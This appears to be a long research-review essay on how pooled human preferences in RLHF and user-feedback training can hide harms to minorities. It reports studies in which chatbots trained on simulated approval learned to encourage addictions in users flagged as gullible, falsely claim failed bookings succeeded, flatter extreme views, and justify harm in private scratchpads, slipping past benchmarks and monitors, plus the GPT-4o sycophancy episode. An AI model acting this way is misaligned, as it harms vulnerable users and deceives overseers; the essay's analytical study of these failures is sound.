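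Levelling down can help the other group when people compete for the same thing. Suppose 90 people from one group and 70 from another see an ad for a flat, all of them apply, and the landlord picks an applicant at random. The second group's chance of getting the flat is about 44 per cent. If only 75 people from the first group see the ad, that chance rises to 48 per cent. This argument doesn't apply to a medical test or a speech recogniser, where one person's good result takes nothing from anyone else. The best rule for housing ads may combine a limit on the gap with a requirement that no group sees fewer ads than before.

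### After the settlement

The agreement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system to the same standard since then.

One legal idea behind such cases is *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority. Private plaintiffs could still sue, because an executive order can't change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. In its complaint against Meta, the government also alleged that the company's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics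 such as race and sex. Such a claim doesn't depend on disparate impact, but it is much harder to make against a company that has removed those inputs and still delivers skewed ads.

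## Language models trained on pooled human preferences

Unlike Meta, which keeps a running estimate of which groups have seen each housing ad, developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually don't record who made each judgement. They pool judgements from many people and fit a single model of what people like. This is the core of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of making a language model helpful. Pooling can hide a harm even from a developer who wants the highest average benefit, because the judgements show which answer each person preferred but not how strongly.

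### From comparisons to a chatbot

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out the usual three steps. The developer first trains a language model on good example answers, which produces a *reference model*. This model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. The developer fits a *reward model* to their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, on the assumption that choices follow the *Bradley–Terry formula*:

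$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model $\pi$ to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

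$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for each answer are from the old model's. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd text that scores well.

### A harm that the scores can't register

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of utility for 90 per cent of users, and worse by 20 units for the other 10 per cent. B is better on average, by (0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 1) = 1.1 units.

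If each person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone in the majority picks A 73 per cent of the time and someone in the minority almost never does. The majority makes 90 per cent of the comparisons, so A wins about 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 of the pooled total, and the reward model scores A 0.65 points higher than the alternative.

Making the harm a hundred times worse would not change the reward model's ranking, because people who already pick B every time can't pick it more often. B has the higher average utility whenever the minority makes up more than about 5 per cent of users, but the reward model ranks B first only if the minority exceeds about 32 per cent.

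Training the language model can then exaggerate the result. If the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, a chatbot trained with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ gives answer A 66 per cent of the time, and one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives it 99.9 per cent of the time.

In most of the earlier cases, the mean hid the harm. Here, the developer never sees the mean utility, which would reveal it.

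### Hidden context and Borda counting

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, whose income is the hidden context. Most of them are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts students who need the grant to afford college.

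They prove that a reward model fitted to enough randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This is an old voting rule, and it can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If people compare only A and B, A wins 60 to 40. If C is included, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons but B wins 70 per cent, so the reward model scores B higher. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether the developer included C, which nobody ranks first.

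The 60 per cent could make A rank first again by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the system works have an incentive to misreport their preferences in ways like this.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried it on a public data set in which some raters judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no label to show which. The spread was wide where the two goals conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. In the example with A and B, the developer could tell from a wide spread that people disagree about A, but not whether the minority loses 20 units or 2,000.

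### How far RLHF can fall below the best average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it could achieve only half of it.

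Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Without the KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number.

| $\beta$ | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
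|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower limit uses an example with a small minority. With $\beta = 5$, suppose 11.2 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. The pooled votes split 50–50 on every pair of answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.112, compared with 0.044 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the data, however many people take part.

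Collecting more data from each person can help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward, but that pairing two comparisons from the same person allows a partial correction. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people about three answers instead of two.

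*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the first example, this doesn't help the minority, because A beats B 66 per cent of the time and Nash learning also chooses A. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the utilities in that example average 0.045 for A and 0.1 for B, a ratio of 2.2. The limit for such sharp preferences is 10, so this is a fairly mild failure by the theory's standard.

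RLHF can do far worse once the penalty keeps it close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, using three answers:

| | Value to the majority | Value to a tiny minority |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a | $1/\beta$ | 0 |
| Answer b | 0 | 1 |
| Answer c | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons are against c, but the reference model almost never produces c, so the chatbot's realistic options are a and b. With $\beta = 5$ and a minority of 3 per cent, b beats c in 3.6 per cent of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2 per cent. RLHF therefore favours b, although a has about 6.5 times its average utility. With $\beta = 10$ and a minority of 0.02 per cent, a has about 500 times the average utility of b. Distortion doesn't measure harm to minorities, because here a tiny minority gets the response it prefers at the majority's expense.

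In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch in that example, where people compared answers that the chatbot would hardly ever give. They study RLHF with capped rewards. In a representative case, distortion is roughly proportional to $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds how much an answer's log-probability can differ between the comparison data and the reference model. If the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best distortion any method can guarantee.

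The two results are compatible. The favourable case is the textbook procedure, in which people compare answers generated by the reference model. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers has less reassurance.

But "decent" refers to the average, so even a distortion of exactly 1 would allow the update from the opening example, in which four of 100 users dropped from 50 points to 30. Gölz and colleagues also apply their analysis to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. Its top model may be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

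### Which participants gain and lose

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) measure each participant's welfare relative to a model that picks between two answers at random, so a negative number means that the person would be better off with the random model.

Under their assumptions, a model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on everyone as a lottery that, for each question, randomly picks one of the people who supplied feedback and copies that person's choice. This matches the 66 per cent for answer A above. A group that makes up a tenth of the participants gets its way on about a tenth of the questions where everyone else disagrees with it, and a group with no participants has no influence.

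One study modeled the tastes of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, fitting a separate description of each person with 15 features. It then tested several training rules on these preferences. Pooled RLHF left some people worse off than coin flips would have. The rule with the highest total welfare also did, so knowing everyone's utilities wouldn't by itself prevent this harm.

Adding a floor on each person's welfare removed these losses. It works like the group floors in the earlier sections, giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the floor lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

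In theory, the loss of total welfare can be unlimited when a small group cares intensely and everyone else leans slightly the other way, as in the example with A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern didn't generally arise in their four data sets, which also covered kidney allocation, food donation and trolley problems. This is some evidence that the extreme case isn't common. However, they used people's choices to infer how strongly they felt. Someone who always rejects A could dislike it mildly but consistently, or could be badly hurt by it, and the choices would look the same.

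### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training a language model for the group it serves worst. To find the groups, their method starts with several reward models, then repeatedly assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices and refits each model to the people assigned to it. It then trains the language model on whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. This resembles the early form of group DRO, which picked the worst group at each step.

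Their main tests used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the part of 60 training users, who belonged to two groups with conflicting tastes. The researchers first fitted ordinary reward models to different mixes of the two groups and checked how often the models predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two groups | Average weighted by group size |
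|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is what a company would see if its test users had the same mix as its training users. It is slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1, even though at that ratio the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

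The researchers then trained chatbots and used GPT-4 to judge how often their answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. On the same pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0 per cent by the minority's. Ordinary RLHF at 10:1 won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The headline gains reported in 2024 were 16 per cent on average and 33 per cent for minorities. The 33 per cent figure is consistent with the relative increase from 45.1 to 60.0, a gain of 15 percentage points.

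Even that comparison may overstate MaxMin's advantage. Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting users who were evenly split between the groups, and they report a single MaxMin result to compare with RLHF at every ratio. If MaxMin learned from balanced data, the fair comparison is with ordinary RLHF at 1:1, which had a 52.0 per cent win rate for the minority, and the gain shrinks to 8 points. The test also had only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little. Two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern, so the whole effect is unlikely to be noise.

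### When the minority is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF treats majority and minority groups roughly equally only once the minority reaches about 20 per cent. This is because it learns each group's reward model from that group's comparisons alone. If a minority supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons, the theoretical limit on the error in its reward model is about 4.5 times what it would be with all 10,000.

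One fix is to train part of the reward model on everybody's comparisons, so that it learns general features of answers, such as brevity or correctness. Each group then needs only a short list of weights for how much it cares about each feature.

They tested this with film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths test, the majority wanted mostly brief answers, while the minority wanted answers that taught by asking guiding questions. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of a model trained on the groups' true preferences, by the minority's standards:

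| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Sharing helped a great deal in maths when the minority was at most 10 per cent, but MaxMin did better at 15 and 20 per cent, so a group with enough data of its own may be better off with its own reward model. MaxMin's maths results are erratic, since it did four times as well with a 1 per cent minority as with a 5 per cent one.

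The tests suited the new method in that the researchers built both groups' preferences from a few overlapping ingredients, which a shared model can exploit. A group with unusual needs would gain less, and if the groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group.

### Robust training without a reward model

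*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In 2024 Ramesh and colleagues combined DPO with group DRO in *group-robust preference optimisation*, which gives more weight to the group whose preferences the model fits worst.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested that idea as one part of a larger method, which also guards against reworded prompts and changed preferences. They trained two small models on a collection of emotional texts and then changed the mix of groups. The figures are for the group whose preferences the model predicted worst:

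| Training | Worst-group accuracy, Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2% |
| Guarding against a changed mix of groups | 76.8% |
| Guarding against reworded prompts | 80.4% |
| Guarding against changes of all three kinds | 81.7% |

Group weighting alone made almost no difference, even though the test changed exactly what it is meant to guard against. On the other model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, it left worst-group accuracy at 83.4 per cent. This may be because of how the groups were defined. Software had sorted similar prompts and answers into six clusters, so each group was a kind of text, unrelated to who was asking.

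In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report bigger gains from splitting the reward model into three. The share of choices predicted correctly rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But they trained no chatbot, and all 60 raters were simulated, in three groups that preferred short, detailed or technical answers. They describe one group as the majority and the other two as minorities, although each had 20 raters. Their result therefore shows what happens when developers average conflicting tastes, but is little evidence of what happens to groups that are outnumbered.

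These experiments therefore don't show how well any of the methods would protect an actual minority. Real people don't divide neatly into those who like brief answers and those who like cheerful ones, and people whom a chatbot serves badly may not know which answer would have been better. The largest model in the tests of worst-group training described here had 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading chatbots have.

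### Gaps between real groups of users

Studies of language and education give a better idea of whom current training serves badly. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues gave reward models matching texts in African American and mainstream American English. On average, the models predicted human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately for the texts in African American English. They often gave those texts lower scores, and they steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. A language model trained on such scores would learn to steer conversations the same way.

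In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested finished chatbots by putting a short user biography before each factual question and varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to answer less accurately for users with less schooling or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. These models are now old and the biographies were invented, so the size of the gap in ordinary use today is unknown.

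Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with Indian and American writers and Daepp and Slaughter's study of Copilot users, both covered earlier, point the same way.

These findings don't prove that pooling preferences caused the gaps. A model trained on little text in a dialect will handle that dialect badly even before preference training, and combining preferences more fairly can't supply the missing knowledge. The reward-model study comes closest to showing a fault in the preference stage itself.

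### Different answers for different people

Every method so far produces one chatbot that treats everyone alike, which is unnecessary for many questions. In the example with A and B, the system could give A to the 90 per cent and B to the rest. Average utility would be 0.9 units higher than if everyone got B and 2 units higher than if everyone got A, and nobody would be hurt.

Personalisation also removes the need for the missing information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the members of a group all like the same answer best, their comparisons are enough to identify it, and the developer never has to weigh one group's loss against another's gain.

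*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) turns this into a training method with a guarantee for each group. This is difficult because groups overlap. A user might be a nurse, over 60 and a Spanish speaker, and 20 such labels give over a million combinations, most of them with hardly any data. The method learns a mix of answers for each label and combines the mixes for each user. As the data grow, every labelled group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, but measured against the group's own best single mix. Adding labels raises the amount of data needed only slowly, but the guarantee for a group with 1 per cent of users requires roughly ten times as many users in total as for a group with 10 per cent.

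They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with the same mix for everyone. A second test used ratings of written answers, but a language model had generated those ratings. Neither test shows how well the method would work for people using a chatbot.

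The guarantee covers a group only if the developer has named it in advance and can recognise its members. Brodkey and colleagues suggest recognising them from settings, custom instructions and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. New users have little of this information, like the newcomers who get average picks from recommenders. Some people will also refuse to share it, perhaps including the students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant but would rather not tell a chatbot what their parents earn. A system with this much information about its users could also learn to exploit them.

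Some answers also affect people other than the user. An allocation rule can't put both of two patients first for the same kidney. A user may enjoy jokes that insult a minority, but members of that minority also have a stake in whether the chatbot writes them. In such cases the developer still has to choose a single policy, and guaranteeing each person or group a minimum level of welfare addresses the harm more directly than fitting the pooled comparisons more closely.

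## A chatbot trained on simulated user approval

A chatbot that adapts its answers to each user can learn to single out the people who reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Only 2 per cent of their simulated therapy clients rated harmful encouragement highly, but a chatbot trained on the ratings still learned to encourage those clients' bad habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Unlike the harmed users in most of the earlier cases, whose low scores were outweighed in the average, these clients had high scores.

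### The training loop

Developers usually pay people to judge a model's answers. Reactions from users, such as the thumbs-up in ChatGPT, are free and keep coming for as long as people use the product, so companies have good reason to train on them. Williams and colleagues imitated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. They repeated four steps:

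1. The chatbot talks to a new batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model, told to put itself in the user's place, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.

The last step uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which can work with a single rated reply, whereas ordinary RLHF needs two replies to the same prompt.

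There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 opening situations that another language model had written. In the main tests every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, and harmful replies appeared within a few rounds:

| Conversation | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A problem such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit |
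| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which always fails because of an error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that hints at the user's own views | Agree, however extreme the views |

Anyone can fall for a false booking confirmation, because users can't see the error message. But many therapy clients would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. So for the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues divided users into those who are *gameable*, meaning a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means, and those who aren't.

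The rating model received different instructions for the two kinds of user. Under these instructions, a gameable user who overspends wants the chatbot to approve of the spending, while a non-gameable one wants the chatbot to advise against it. The chatbot received background notes instead of these instructions. The notes, written as if from earlier conversations, described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

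The chatbot learned to use the notes to decide how to treat each user. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, it encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank. In one example, from a version trained with 10 per cent gameable users, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine is tempted to use it again to get through his shifts. The chatbot told him to go ahead when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as willing to think about what his addiction was doing to his family.

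### Why approval rewards telling users apart

Suppose 98 of 100 users rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other two rate good advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, good advice gets a mean rating of 7.92 and harmful encouragement gets 2.14. Maximising the mean therefore protects the two gameable users, and would do so until such users made up about 55 per cent of the total.

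A chatbot that can tell users apart scores higher still. It gives good advice to the 98 and encouragement to the two, for a mean of 8.02. No policy scores higher, and this would be true even with one gameable user in a million. The trade-off between the groups' interests was the only thing keeping the two users safe, and personalisation, which the previous section described as a way to avoid such trade-offs, removes it.

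Robust objectives and tail metrics make matters worse if they use the same ratings. The table adds a second score, the actual benefit to the user, on the assumption that good advice is worth 6 points to anyone and harmful encouragement is worth nothing:

| | Good advice for everyone | Encouragement for the two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 7.92 | 8.02 |
| Mean rating of the two least satisfied users | 4 | 8 |
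| Gap in ratings between the two groups | 4 | 1 |
| Mean benefit | 6 | 5.88 |
| Mean benefit of the two users who benefit least | 6 | 0 |

The mean rating barely moves, but the tail mean doubles, because the people who dislike good advice were the least satisfied users. Group DRO with perfect labels for who is gameable would see the same jump from 4 to 8. A limit on the gap between groups would also favour the harmful version. (If the two had rated good advice 8, like everyone else, the tail mean would be 8 in both columns and would simply miss the change.)

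If the developer scores versions by how much they benefit users, even the ordinary mean is enough to rule out the harmful version. The problem is what the developer scores, as it was with the approving users in the opening example. But users supply ratings for free, while someone has to work out how much they benefit.

*TherapyGym* (2026) tries to do that for therapy. It also trains a chatbot on simulated patients, but it rewards clinical skill and safety instead of the patient's satisfaction. Human judges scored the chatbot's safety violations at 0.20 after training, down from 0.38, and its skill at 0.57, up from 0.15. Both scores improved, but 0.20 is still a high level of violations for a therapist.

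### Benchmarks that missed the change

Williams and colleagues then ran publicly available tests on the trained chatbots. Two measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by changing a correct quiz answer after the user suggests a wrong one. A third measured how often the chatbot completed a sentence with toxic text.

The researchers expected these tests to detect the problem, because the bad behaviour had spread beyond the conversations that taught it. For example, a chatbot trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings. Yet the scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

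The benchmark questions include no notes about a dependent or gullible user, so they never trigger the behaviour. Reading real conversations would work better, but a small random sample could easily miss the behaviour too. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

Another language model could detect the overt harm in the therapy and political conversations when given the chatbot's replies. That check needs the conversations the chatbot trained on, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't have. It also worked much less well on the booking and advice conversations, where the harm was subtler.

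When the researchers asked the chatbot to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor reading the scratchpad for stated bad intentions would therefore have found few.

Newer tests check for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in the beliefs and actions of people in the US, the UK and India who talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. This is much closer to measuring the harm than a quiz is, but a test can only detect targeting if its participants include the kind of people the model targets.

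### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two fixes. The simpler one mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. It reduced the harm only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the bad replies, but the chatbot still learned the behaviour from borderline ones that got through. This is probably because, among the replies that passed, the slightly more encouraging ones still got better ratings, and training pushed the chatbot further in that direction.

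In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking at all. The filter rarely caught this, although its instructions explicitly listed hiding errors as a form of deception. A customer will discover a fake booking by the time they reach the airport, but someone talked out of a trip may never know that anything went wrong.

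### How much the simulation proves

A model, rather than real people, supplied the ratings in this study. The researchers told it that some users want approval for harmful behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority, and that people often reward flattery or fail to foresee later harm. They add that repeating the experiment on real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. That seems fair, but the study shows only what this kind of training does if gameable users exist and the chatbot can recognise them.

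The second condition is where the set-up looks most generous, since the notes all but told the chatbot whom to target. The researchers therefore tried other cues, this time with half the users gameable:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| A liking for red instead of blue | Learned faster than with the original notes |
| Fairly clear hints in the user's message, with no notes | Learned faster than with the original notes |
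| Faint hints in the message, with no notes | Hard to tell users apart after one message, easy after two |
| Nothing in the opening message | Harmful replies to 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others |

The colour result suggests that the word "gullible" wasn't essential and may even have slowed learning by making a safety-trained chatbot more careful. The last row shows that targeting mistakes can also hurt people who never wanted encouragement.

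But a weak cue can be enough when half the users are gameable. With the ratings in the earlier example, encouragement gets a higher expected rating once the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 55 per cent. To reach that threshold from an even split, a cue has to be only 1.2 times as common among gameable users as among the rest, compared with about 59 times if 2 per cent of users are gameable. So these tests address the objection about explicit notes, but not for a group as small as the one in the headline result. Real chatbots with long memories may well have cues strong enough to identify such a small group.

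Whether someone is gameable may also depend on the situation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that susceptibility depended on how a model framed its message, with appeals to authority and emotion having the strongest effects. It concludes that susceptibility isn't necessarily a fixed trait. A company that labelled its vulnerable users only once could miss someone who usually welcomes blunt advice but wants reassurance after a bad week.

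Training on feedback from paid annotators carries less of this risk, according to Williams and colleagues, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't target a particular annotator's weaknesses.

### Larger and newer models

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in those models too.

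In a broader follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the therapy, advice and political conversations. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest.

Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy conversations, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in treatment, but more in advice and political conversations, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The advice conversations included no information about the user's character, so the model had to use writing style to detect who was looking for validation, and larger models were better at this. When the researchers told the model it was a therapist, size no longer correlated with harm. When they also described vulnerable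 users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those for therapy.

The protection in therapy came from safety training. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without it became roughly as harmful as the smallest chatbots. It was also hard to predict which models would become harmful. One with 4 billion parameters treated both kinds of user alike at the start, but ended up targeting gameable users more than either of two smaller models did. Most safety benchmarks didn't help predict this, but a sycophancy test did, mainly for the advice conversations.

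The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues used KTO in a way that picks the ten best-rated conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply can have a large influence. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which gives rare replies fewer chances to influence training. Their ratings also allowed a harmless way to please users, since replies that asked the user questions tended to score higher in the therapy and advice conversations. Half their users were gameable, so they didn't retest the 2 per cent result, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

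### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can add to a message from Meta AI, the company's assistant. They fitted a reward model to predict which messages would get one, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. An A/B test compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts:

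| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Safety violations on test prompts also rose slightly in both heart-trained versions, from 11.4 per cent to nearly 13.

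Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28 per cent rise is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Someone who never sends hearts contributes zero to this average whatever the chatbot does, so they could get much worse answers without lowering it. The test compares two means, and Han and colleagues break the result down by topic but not by type of user. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one might expect more lonely or distressed people than among users asking for a recipe. These results aren't evidence that the chatbot manipulated these users, because the experiment wasn't designed to test for that.

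### What real users approve of

Better evidence on whether people approve of harmful conversations comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

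Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Many of those users said they regretted it. So users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

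In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is well below the 2 per cent in the simulation, but the rate is for conversations rather than people, and a vulnerable person isn't necessarily gameable.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited this kind of harm, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer. The share of harmful answers among those selected changed little as the number of candidates grew. The reward model therefore favoured harmful answers less than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't steer the chatbot away from them either.

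## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test averages and users in crisis

OpenAI, like Meta, has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users had liked the model in the trial before its release.

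### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for correctness, safety, how much users like them and other qualities. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

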